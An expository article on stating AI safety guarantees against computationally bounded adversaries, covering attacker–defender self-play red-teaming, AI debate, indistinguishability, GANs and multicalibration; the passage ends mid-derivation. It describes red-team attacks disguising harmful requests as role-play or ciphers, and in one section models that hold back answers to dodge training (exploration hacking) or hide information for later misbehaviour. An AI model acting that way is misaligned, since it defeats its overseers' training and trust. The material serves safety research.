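# Alignment guarantees stated against a class of computationally bounded adversaries

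## Games, adversaries and bounded computation

Developers train some AI systems against an opponent. One model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers while another learns to resist them, or two models argue against each other before a judge. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, suggests an argument for the safety of systems trained this way. If training has reached an equilibrium, a state in which no opponent could do better by changing its play, then the system has no weakness left for an opponent to use. This equilibrium-based safety claim covers only the training adversary, meaning the opponents that the game allowed. The deployment attacker, who tries to make the finished system fail, may have more computing power or a trick that never came up in training.

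Cryptographers met the same difficulty decades ago and responded by specifying which opponents a guarantee covers, usually by limiting their computing power. A safety claim in this style would be that no test in a specified class can distinguish the system's outputs from those of a trusted reference by more than a stated margin. Judging whether this improves on an appeal to equilibrium alone, or on a guarantee against every possible opponent, requires some ideas from game theory and from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems take.

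### Games and equilibria

A two-player game gives each player a set of strategies and a payoff for every pair of choices. The game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so one number per pair is enough to describe it. Suppose an attacker's prompt can hide a harmful request in either a role-play story or a cipher, and a defender has a filter for each but time to run only one. The defender scores 1 when the filter matches the attack and −1 when it does not, and the attacker scores the opposite.

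| Payoff to the defender | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs the role-play filter | 1 | −1 |
| Defender runs the cipher filter | −1 | 1 |

A best response is a strategy with the highest payoff against a given opposing strategy. The attacker's best response to the role-play filter is the cipher, and the defender's best response to the cipher is the cipher filter. The attacker then switches back to role-play, and the cycle repeats. The players can settle only by randomising. If each flips a fair coin to choose, the average payoff is 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is called a Nash equilibrium.

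In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount, usually written α, by switching strategies. If the defender runs the role-play filter 55% of the time while the attacker still flips a fair coin, the average payoff remains 0, but an attacker who switched to the cipher every time would earn 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. These strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium with α = 0.1.

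These results hold only for the strategies in the table. If we add a third column for an attack that neither filter catches, with −1 in both rows, the defender's fair coin guarantees only −1 instead of 0.

So far the players have chosen simultaneously. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. A defender who has to commit to a single filter gets −1, because the attacker picks the other attack. If the attacker has to commit to a single attack, the defender gets 1. A leader who can commit to a coin flip avoids the penalty, because the follower sees the odds but not the result, and the value is 0 again. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game when both players can randomise freely. Players with limited computing power may be unable to carry out the random mix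 the theorem requires, and then the order can matter.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the definition that the later sections need. Let the leader play $a$ and the follower play $b$, with payoffs $L(a,b)$ to the leader and $F(a,b)$ to the follower. Write $\beta(a)$ for the follower's reply to $a$, and $a^*$ for the strategy that the leader in fact chooses. An α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium satisfies

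$$\max_{b} F(a,b) - F(a,\beta(a)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } a,$$

$$\max_{a} L(a,\beta(a)) - L(a^*,\beta(a^*)) \le \alpha.$$

The follower's reply must be nearly optimal against every strategy the leader could have chosen, and the leader's choice must be nearly optimal given those replies. An exact equilibrium has α = 0. In the version of AI debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, the proof determines the order of play. The leader's honest strategy wins against any follower, so the leader can safely go first. The proof builds the follower's strategy by playing the leader's strategy repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the leader has committed.

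### Training as a game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, turn the attacker and defender of the table into language models. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model in both roles. As attacker, the model receives a seed prompt, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. It plans a disguise in hidden reasoning and sends only the rewritten prompt $y_A$. As defender, it writes a response $y_D$ without access to that reasoning. A separate reward model then gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower:

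$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two roles' strategies. Some seeds are harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those. Without them the defender could succeed by refusing everything.

Training an attacker against a fixed defender tends to produce a narrow range of attacks, because the attacker needs only one good response to a fixed strategy. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, its prompts converged on a few patterns, including "disinformation campaign". Training the attacker and defender together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

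Other designs change the rules of the game. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models and treats the game as sequential, because a real defender reads the prompt before answering. Its equilibrium therefore requires a best response to each prompt, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only a best response to the attacker's usual mix of prompts. (In the table, a defender who saw the attack itself would win every time.) *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum requirement, so the attacker's and defender's rewards need not be exact opposites.

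Debate is a game for questions that a human cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. If the claim holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the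 truth as convincingly as they can.

Actual training does not solve such games exactly. In *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate that a debater limited to 100 words has around $2^{1700}$ possible statements, far too many to list. They model an AI as a device that can quickly find an approximate best response to its opponent's past play. Earlier results show that even with a perfect device of this kind, a player cannot learn efficiently over repeated rounds, but can if the device adds random noise to the payoffs before searching. If both players use the algorithm that Chen and colleagues build on this noisy device, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' choices to depend on a shared signal. Wen and colleagues also call the exact equilibrium of their game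 generally intractable, and approximate it by alternately updating each model while freezing the other.

Researchers keep working on idealised games because experiments alone cannot show how a system will behave in untested situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* that high assurance will take formal guarantees as well as observation. It wants to know when methods for supervising strong AI systems with humans or weaker systems have desirable equilibria, when such methods are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, looks for principled reasons to think that good behaviour in training and evaluation will carry over to situations that developers cannot easily control. One such reason would be an asymptotic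 guarantee, a proof that a training protocol reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution aims to prove this under stated assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks. Its founders acknowledge that safe equilibria are useless if practical training cannot reach them.

### Circuits and tests

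The theory in the 2018 debate proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Later work drops that assumption; *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for instance, describes a game that the honest side can win with strategies of limited running time. Stating a limit requires a measure of computation, and complexity theorists often use the size of a Boolean circuit, which is its number of gates. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes a fixed number of bits and, in the cases that matter here, outputs one bit. One gate is enough to check whether the second bit of a string is zero, but checking whether a string appears on a long list with no pattern to exploit takes a number of gates that grows with the list. Circuit size does not depend on any programming language or make of computer, and it applies to neural networks too, since a circuit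 can carry out the arithmetic of any network of fixed size and precision. With roughly $2^n$ gates, a circuit can store an answer for every possible input of $n$ bits, so a class with no size limit contains every possible test.

A distinguisher, or test for short, receives a sample from one of two sources, $X$ or $Y$, and outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict on which source produced it. Its advantage is the difference in how often it outputs 1:

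$$\big|\Pr[D(X)=1] - \Pr[D(Y)=1]\big|.$$

An advantage of 0 means that the test's verdict carries no information, and an advantage of 1 means that it is always right, up to swapping the labels. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) describes several flawed sources of 8-bit strings that are supposed to be random. In one, the second bit is always zero. A test that outputs 1 when the second bit is zero does so every time on this source and half the time on random strings, so its advantage is 1/2. In another, every bit and every pair of bits looks perfectly random, but bits 2, 3 and 6 always contain an even number of ones. A test that looks at only one or two bits has no advantage against this source, but a circuit of fewer than ten gates that looks at bits 2, 3 and 6 has an advantage of 1/2.

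Advantage also grows with the number of samples. For a third source, whose strings contain slightly too many ones, a test that counts the ones has an advantage of about 0.215 on one string, 0.751 on twenty and 0.998 on two hundred. A bound on advantage that is small enough for one output can therefore be too weak for a system that produces millions.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable against a class, with error ε, if no test in the class has an advantage above ε. For a class of circuits, the definition has two fixed numbers, the largest allowed size and the largest allowed advantage. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) gives the standard form in cryptography, which uses growth rates instead. The class contains every algorithm whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the strings, and as the strings grow longer, each algorithm's advantage must eventually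 fall below one divided by any polynomial in that length. A claim about one trained model needs the version with fixed numbers, because the model has a fixed size. If the class has no limit, the largest advantage equals the statistical distance between the sources, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

### The pseudorandom generator

Two distributions can be very far apart in statistical distance and still be computationally indistinguishable, and cryptography depends on this gap. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. The University of Ottawa lecture begins with a toy generator that turns 3 bits into 4. It has only 8 seeds, so it can produce at most 8 of the 16 possible 4-bit strings. An opponent who lists these outputs and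 checks whether a sample is on the list will accept everything the generator produces and at most half of all random strings, which gives an advantage of at least 1/2.

With a seed of 1,024 bits and an output of 2,048, the possible outputs make up at most one part in $2^{1024}$ of all strings of the output's length. The generator's statistical distance from random is therefore almost 1, the maximum. The list test would have an advantage of almost exactly 1, but it would have to search up to $2^{1024}$ entries, which no physical computer could do. The definition still has to allow some error ε, because a small circuit can recognise one known output, which gives it an advantage of about $2^{-1024}$.

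Indistinguishability is useful because it allows substitution. Goldreich shows that an efficient program that relies on random coin tosses behaves in effect the same when a pseudorandom generator supplies them. Suppose someone could efficiently find an input on which the program's output changes, and an efficient check could detect the change. Running the program on that input with a string of unknown origin as its coin tosses, then applying the check, would be an efficient test that distinguishes the generator's output from true randomness. This contradicts the assumption that the generator is pseudorandom. As a circuit, the combined test has the gates of the program plus the gates of the check, so the class of adversaries in the guarantee has to include circuits of that size.

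Nobody has proved that generators good against all efficient tests exist. They exist exactly when one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A proof that they exist would also settle whether P equals NP. Against much weaker classes, such as tests with very little memory, Goldreich describes generators that need no unproved assumption. In cryptography, the test may use more computation than the generator, but when the aim is only to remove randomness from a known algorithm, the generator may use more computation than the test, which makes it easier to build.

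Long before this theory, programmers used random-number generators that had only passed a set of statistical tests. Goldreich warns that passing these tests does not show that a generator will pass a new one or suit an untried application. For example, the source with the hidden pattern in bits 2, 3 and 6 would have passed every test on single bits and pairs of bits.

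## Stating a safety claim against a named class of adversaries

Several papers that train language models through attacker–defender games also prove what an equilibrium of the game would imply about safety. The proofs are short, so the strength of each result depends mostly on its assumptions.

### What published equilibrium claims assume

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. An unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one at least 0, and they assume a plain refusal earns 0. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

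Wen and colleagues get a stronger conclusion from their sequential game, whose equilibrium requires a best response to each prompt. They count a response as safe when its reward is at least 0, and they assume that every prompt has some safe response, such as a refusal. A best response uses only the responses with the highest reward, so every response that the defender might give earns at least 0 and is therefore safe.

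*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* claims that an equilibrium exists and is unique for its method, AdvGame, but does not claim that the method is safe. The argument assumes that each player can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently, which a neural network cannot do. It also assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the judge's preference between two responses depends only on the difference in their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Both players are also penalized for moving away from their starting models. The defender in the derivation knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt and has to guess.

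A different kind of claim concerns competition between AI providers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. Each provider $i$ has a utility $U_i(a,y)$ that depends on the user's action $a$ and the state of the world $y$, and the user has her own utility $u(a,y)$. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's, up to a constant $c$:

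$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } a, y.$$

In their example, a doctor consults diagnostic models that each favour one drug company's products. If every relevant company has a model on the market, the biases cancel and the average of the models' utilities matches the doctor's.

Under this assumption, the user's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium among the providers is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. At equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use, which gives one inequality per provider. Averaging these inequalities with the weights $w_i$ bounds the user's own utility, with an error of ε on each side. The averaging works only if the user would end up making the same decisions whichever provider switched, which is true when the ideal rule lets her learn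 her best action. The user must also know every provider's rule and respond optimally. Collina and colleagues relax the optimal-response requirement in a second theorem, where she only has to choose better actions more often, but the bound has a further error term. Neither theorem covers providers that collude, because a Nash equilibrium considers only one player switching at a time.

### Three gaps in "the game is at equilibrium"

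A system can be harmful at equilibrium. Suppose the defender can do no better on prompt P than refuse, for a reward of 0, and the attacker always sends P. On another prompt, Q, the defender gives an excellent answer half the time, for a reward of 1, and a harmful one the other half, for −1. The average reward on Q is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to Q. The defender loses nothing by handling Q badly, since Q never comes up. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer Q harmfully half the time. Wen and colleagues point out that when responses are random, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average, so good responses can offset harmful ones. The theorem of Wen and colleagues rules this case out because it requires a best response to Q as well.

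AdvGame's equilibrium can include harm for another reason. Its defender has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the hidden score and β is the weight of the penalty, set to 0.1 in the experiments. No response that the starting model could give ever reaches probability zero. If the judge prefers a safe response to a harmful one with odds of 9 to 1, the equilibrium cuts the harmful response's odds against the safe one by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. With odds of 3 to 2 the factor is only 58. If the judge cannot tell which of the two is harmful, the factor is 1, and the harmful response stays as common relative to the safe one as it was before training.

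The equilibrium also covers only the strategies that the game permits. In an appendix on the scope of their theorem, Liu and colleagues limit it to attackers that follow the prescribed format and can still write harmless prompts. AdvGame's attacker must preserve the meaning of the original request and stay close to natural language. This excludes attacks made of unreadable strings, which succeeded more often than readable ones against the trained defenders. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another part of its research agenda, lists as a more general open problem how well safety mechanisms hold up if the AI has actions that nobody anticipated. The game in the appendix also restricts the defender, forbidding it to refuse harmless requests, yet the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted defender answers harmless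 requests and is still safe on every prompt.

Training may also stop short of equilibrium. In MAGIC's training, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing a harmful request and −1.5 for complying, so each failure lowers its reward by 3. If its average reward is within 0.03 of the best possible against the training attacker's usual prompts, it complies with harmful requests in at most 1% of games. But all of those failures could come from a single prompt that the training attacker sends 1% of the time and that always works. A deployment attacker who found this prompt could send only that prompt. The guarantee for every prompt therefore depends on training reaching the equilibrium exactly.

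### From equilibrium to indistinguishability

A different choice of game puts all three gaps into the claim itself. Let one player be the system and the other a tester, who picks a distinguisher $D$ from a class $\mathcal{C}$. Write $S$ for inputs paired with the system's outputs, and $R$ for the same inputs paired with the outputs of a trusted reference. The tester's payoff, which the system tries to minimise, is

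$$\mathrm{Adv}(S,D) = \Pr[D(S)=1] - \Pr[D(R)=1].$$

If the class contains the opposite of each of its tests, the largest payoff equals the largest advantage defined earlier, and the absolute value is unnecessary.

Now suppose that $S^*$ and $D^*$ form an α-approximate Nash equilibrium. The tester cannot gain more than α by switching, so every $D$ in $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Adv}(S^*,D) \le \mathrm{Adv}(S^*,D^*) + \alpha.$$

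The system could have copied the reference, which would have reduced the tester's payoff to 0. Since the system cannot gain more than α by switching either, $\mathrm{Adv}(S^*,D^*) \le \alpha$. Together these give

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{Adv}(S^*,D) \le 2\alpha.$$

The system is therefore indistinguishable from the reference against $\mathcal{C}$, with error ε = 2α. If the system cannot copy the reference exactly but could get within η of it on every test in $\mathcal{C}$, the bound becomes 2α + η. Here η measures the error that remains even at equilibrium, and α measures how far training fell short of equilibrium. The argument covers only tests in $\mathcal{C}$, so the bound does not limit the advantage of a test outside it.

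The equilibrium is also only one way to reach the conclusion. If someone can show by other means that no test in the class has an advantage above ε against the finished system, the conclusion holds regardless of how training went.

To turn this into a statement about harm, suppose the class contains a harm detector $h$, a test that outputs 1 when it classifies a response as harmful. Its advantage is at most ε like that of any other member, so

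$$\Pr[h(S)=1] \le \Pr[h(R)=1] + \varepsilon.$$

If the detector flags 1 in 1,000 of the reference's outputs and ε is 0.005, it flags at most 6 in 1,000 of the system's. Most of that figure comes from ε, so a claim about rare harms needs an ε no larger than the harm rate it is meant to limit. The bound is also an average over all inputs. Suppose 2% of prompts are medical. Even if the class also contains a version of the detector that flags only harmful responses to medical prompts, the harm rate on those prompts could exceed the reference's by as much as 25 percentage points (0.005 / 0.02).

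### The five parts of a claim

A safety claim against a class of adversaries has to specify a reference, an input distribution, the class, the access its members have, and an error. The table lists these for Liu and colleagues' theorem.

| Part | What it specifies | Self-RedTeam's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The trusted source of outputs | A defender that refuses every prompt |
| Input distribution | The prompts that the averages run over | Prompts that a permitted attacker writes from the seed requests |
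| Class | The adversaries and tests that the bound covers | All permitted attackers, with one test: whether the reward model scores the response as unsafe |
| Access | What the adversaries and tests can see and do | The attacker sees the seed and sends one prompt; the reward model sees the prompt and the response but no hidden reasoning |
| Error | The largest allowed advantage | Zero at an exact equilibrium if responses are deterministic; unknown for the trained model |

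The claim is that, for prompts any permitted attacker writes from the seed requests, the reward model scores the defender's responses as unsafe at most ε more often than it scores refusals as unsafe. The claim still lacks a value for ε. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's win rate on harmlessness settled near 100% during training, but they measured this against the attacker in the same training run, which is only one member of the class.

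The rewriting also shows how the reference and the class depend on each other. A system that refuses everything would satisfy this claim, because the only test is for harm. Adding a test for refusals would not fix this while the reference always refuses, because a helpful system would then fail. A claim that also covers helpfulness needs a reference that answers harmless requests.

### Outside attackers, other players and the model itself

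The adversary in a claim may be someone outside the system. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define security against such an attacker through a game. They start from a predicate φ, which is true when a response is correct, useful and harmless given the prompt and its context. A system is $p$-complete if its responses satisfy φ with probability at least $p$ on prompts from any efficient algorithm that has not seen the model. In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and wins if φ is false. The attacker's advantage is

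$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p),$$

and the system is ε-secure if no attacker that runs in polynomial time has an advantage above ε. If a system fails on 2% of prompts without an attack and an attacker can raise this to 5%, the attacker's advantage is 0.03.

The definition specifies separately whether the attacker can read the model's weights, query the model before choosing a prompt, tamper with the training data in a given round, or insert text into the context. It also excludes trivial wins, such as filling the training data with the statement that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Villa and colleagues use the definition to prove that a generator and a filter, each secure for its own part of φ, form a secure system together. Developers could therefore make claims about components separately and combine them.

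The definition subtracts the system's ordinary failure rate, so a system that fails half the time without any attack can still count as highly secure. For this reason, $p$ has to be reported with ε. Villa and colleagues state that φ cannot be implemented, because no algorithm defines what is correct, useful and harmless. Nobody can therefore run the game exactly as written, and any measured ε will depend on an imperfect harm detector. If that detector misses a type of harm, the bound on its verdicts does not limit how much of that harm the system produces. A later section covers how the guarantee changes when an attacker chooses the inputs.

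The adversary may instead be the other player in a protocol, such as the opposing debater or a competing provider. This player has a defined turn and pursues the payoff the designers set, so the claim can limit its strategies relative to its opponent's. For example, AISI notes that the guarantee in prover-estimator debate requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover by some factor.

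The adversary may also be the model under training, which AISI says could happen in two ways. In exploration hacking, a player withholds its best answer so that training never samples and reinforces it. In exploitable search, a model picks among equally good solutions to serve a hidden aim, for example by leaving information in its output that will help it misbehave later. Exploration hacking directly undermines the equilibrium argument, because an attacker that holds back makes α look smaller than it is. This has already happened in a harmless form. Wen and colleagues and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* both report that a safety-trained Llama model tended to refuse when asked to write attacks. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of attacks, and the other paper used a version with the refusal behaviour removed. Without those steps, the defender could have looked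 secure only because the attacker refused to write attacks.

AISI makes two suggestions for stating what a model should achieve when correctness is out of reach. One, offered as an initial guess, is to define a model as honest if no small circuit can do much better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. These circuits can call an AI player's strategy as a subroutine, so they can use what that player can work out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 wrong. If all the errors concern one manufacturer's drugs, a circuit that checks the drug's name can pick them out, and the model fails. If no small circuit can find a pattern in the errors, the model passes. AISI hopes that such a definition would let debate return a model's genuine best guess on questions with no perfect answer, where current theorems guarantee nothing. However, the definition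 does not depend on intent, so a model that knew little about that manufacturer's drugs would fail just like one that lied about them.

The other suggestion applies to systems that reason with probabilities. Ideally, such a system would report the true posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from all the evidence by Bayes' rule. Computing these exactly can take exponential time even for modest networks. AISI therefore suggests asking for outcome indistinguishability from the true posterior, meaning that no test in the class should be able to distinguish outcomes drawn from the system's probabilities from outcomes drawn from the true ones. The claim can refer to a posterior that nobody can compute because it requires a match only on the tests in the class.

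### A warning from generative adversarial networks

Machine learning researchers have a decade of experience with a game whose payoff is a tester's advantage. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network (the generator) turns random noise into samples such as images, and another (the discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator does no better than guessing. Early analyses concluded that the generated distribution must then be close to the real one, but they assumed an extremely powerful discriminator and unlimited data.

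Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, analysed the game with discriminators of limited size. They measured the distance between two distributions by the largest advantage of any discriminator in the class. For discriminators with $p$ parameters, they proved that this distance is nearly the same whether one computes it from the full distributions or from samples, once the number of samples reaches roughly

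$$m \approx \frac{p \log (p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and terms for how smooth the networks are. The reason is that a class of this size contains only so many meaningfully different discriminators. With enough samples, every one of them has almost the same average output on the sample as on the full distribution.

The same fact means that a generator can memorise $m$ real images and output one of them at random, and no discriminator in the class will have an advantage much above ε. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6 billion images. The variety of possible images can be far greater, because it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. If the real distribution is continuous, its statistical distance from any distribution over a finite list is 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,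 explains that when a class of discriminators measures a small distance, either the distributions may really be close or the class may be too weak to detect the difference.

Making the discriminators larger forces this generator to memorise a longer list but does not solve the problem in general. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built generators from pseudorandom generators, so their result rests on a standard cryptographic assumption. These generators are networks of constant depth and polynomial size whose outputs are far from the target distribution. No polynomial-size discriminator whose output changes smoothly with its input can detect this, even with unlimited data and an optimal generator.

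How much this weakens a safety claim depends on what the class contains. If the class includes a harm detector, the memorising generator's harm rate is still within ε of the real distribution's, because that bound relies only on the detector. The generator's output can still be badly wrong in variety, rare cases and anything else that no member of the class measures. GAN researchers who inferred closeness from a discriminator's failure drew an unqualified conclusion from a result that held only relative to the discriminator class.

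### The case for the unqualified claim

One argument for the plain equilibrium claim is its broad scope. The theorem of Wen and colleagues covers every prompt and response, with no error term or list of tests. Attackers in deployment will not respect the limits a developer wrote into a claim, and a developer who chooses the class may choose a weak one. Liu and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium theorem is useful even if training never reaches equilibrium. It shows that the procedure's endpoint is a safe model, and it gives a reason to keep training both roles, because fixing either one removes the process that leads towards equilibrium.

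This last argument is a good reason to train in a certain way, but it is not evidence about the resulting model. The theorem assumes a defender that gives the best possible response to every prompt, under a reward that separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Such a defender is safe whatever the attacker does, and the proof never uses the attacker's half of the equilibrium. The plain claim leaves out the open questions of how close the trained defender comes to this ideal, on which prompts, and by whose judgement. Naming a class of adversaries does not narrow the guarantee, because the training adversary was already limited. A developer can still choose a weak class, but reviewers can then see that choice in writing and object to it.

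The unqualified claim is still better in one way, because it applies to each prompt separately. A bound on average advantage can hold even if the system fails every time on some rare prompt. Adding a test that recognises that prompt to the class of adversaries barely helps, because the test's advantage can never exceed the probability that the prompt comes up.

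## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability, AISI's suggested target for systems that reason with probabilities, comes from research into what a predicted probability can mean. Nobody can check a 60% forecast of rain tomorrow against repeated trials, because tomorrow happens only once. In *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (2026), Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth point out that a language model's probability for the next word after 50 pages of text has the same problem, because no two texts share the same 50 pages. They propose requiring only that a predictor pass a set of simple tests that the true probabilities would pass and that data can check. Multicalibration is one such requirement, and it implies a bound on the advantage of every test in a class.

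### From calibration to strict multicalibration

Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that an AI system's answer contains an error, a use that Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, suggest. Write $x$ for the question and answer, $p(x)$ for the estimate, and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer contains an error and 0 if not. The predictor is calibrated if

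$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ it outputs.}$$

If a predictor is calibrated, 30% of the answers with an estimate of 30% contain errors. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, $\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)] - p(x)\,\big|$. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated, and that a calibrated predictor can still be very inaccurate for a small group of patients.

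Multiaccuracy deals with groups. It starts from a class $\mathcal{C}$ of weightings $c(x)$, where a weighting might be 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and requires

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - p(x))\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

For medical questions, this means that the average estimate roughly matches the actual error rate. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show that this condition is identical to a notion of indistinguishability that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan defined in 2009, before the condition had its current name.

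A predictor can be multiaccurate without being calibrated. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two people who are equally likely to be drawn, each with a 1/2 probability of outcome 1. The predictor assigns 0 to one person and 1 to the other. Its average prediction is 1/2, which matches the average outcome, so it is perfectly multiaccurate on the whole population. But whether it predicts 0 or 1, the outcome is 1 half the time, so its expected calibration error is 1/2.

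Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018. Their concern was fairness to groups that overlap, such as those defined by combinations of gender, race and income, where a predictor could be accurate for each large group and still mistreat people in an intersection. Multicalibration applies the multiaccuracy condition separately among the inputs that receive the same prediction:

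$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - p(x)) \mid p(x)\,]\,\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

If the class contains the group of medical questions, about 30% of the medical answers with an estimated 30% chance of error must contain errors, and the same must hold for every other estimate.

Multicalibration is stronger than calibration and multiaccuracy combined. Suppose half of all questions are medical and half are legal. Within each type, half the answers get an estimated 30% chance of error and half get 70%. The table shows the actual error rates.

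| | Estimate of 30% | Estimate of 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Legal | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The bottom row shows that the predictor is calibrated. It is also multiaccurate for both types, since the average estimate for each is 50%. But medical answers with an estimate of 30% are wrong 40% of the time, and the multicalibration error is 0.05.

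Strict multicalibration, a term from Dwork, Lin and colleagues, changes the order of two operations in the formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - p(x)) \mid p(x)\,]\,\big|\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The ordinary version of multicalibration averages over predictions first and then picks the worst group. The strict version picks the worst group at each prediction, so it requires the predictor to be multiaccurate at most of the values it outputs. An example from Dwork, Lin and colleagues, restated here in terms of hospitals, shows the difference. There are 100 hospitals with 100 patients each, and at hospital number $i$ exactly $i$ patients will develop sepsis. The predictor gives every patient there a probability of $i$%. For each hospital, the class contains the group of patients who will develop sepsis. Each group reveals an error at only one hospital,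 so averaging over all 100 reduces the error to at most 0.0025. The strict error is about 0.17, because at nearly every prediction some group shows a large error. Rounding the predictions to $k$ evenly spaced values brings the two notions closer. A predictor with ordinary error $\varepsilon$ has a strict error of at most $k\varepsilon + 1/(2k)$ after rounding. With ten values, the strict error in the hospital example would be at most 0.075.

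### Outcome indistinguishability and its proof

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, compare two sources of data. The real source draws an input $x$ and reports its actual outcome $y$. The simulated source draws $x$ from the same distribution and then generates an outcome $\tilde{y}$, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable against a class of distinguishers, with error ε, if every $D$ in the class satisfies

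$$\big|\Pr[D(x,y)=1] - \Pr[D(x,\tilde{y})=1]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

This is a safety claim of the five-part kind, with real outcomes as the trusted reference.

A short calculation links the definition to multiaccuracy. The verdict $D(x,y)$ equals $D(x,0)$ plus $y$ times the difference $D(x,1)-D(x,0)$. The first term has the same average under both sources and cancels, and $\tilde{y}$ averages to $p(x)$, which leaves

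$$\text{advantage} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D(x,1)-D(x,0))\,(y-p(x))\big]\,\big|.$$

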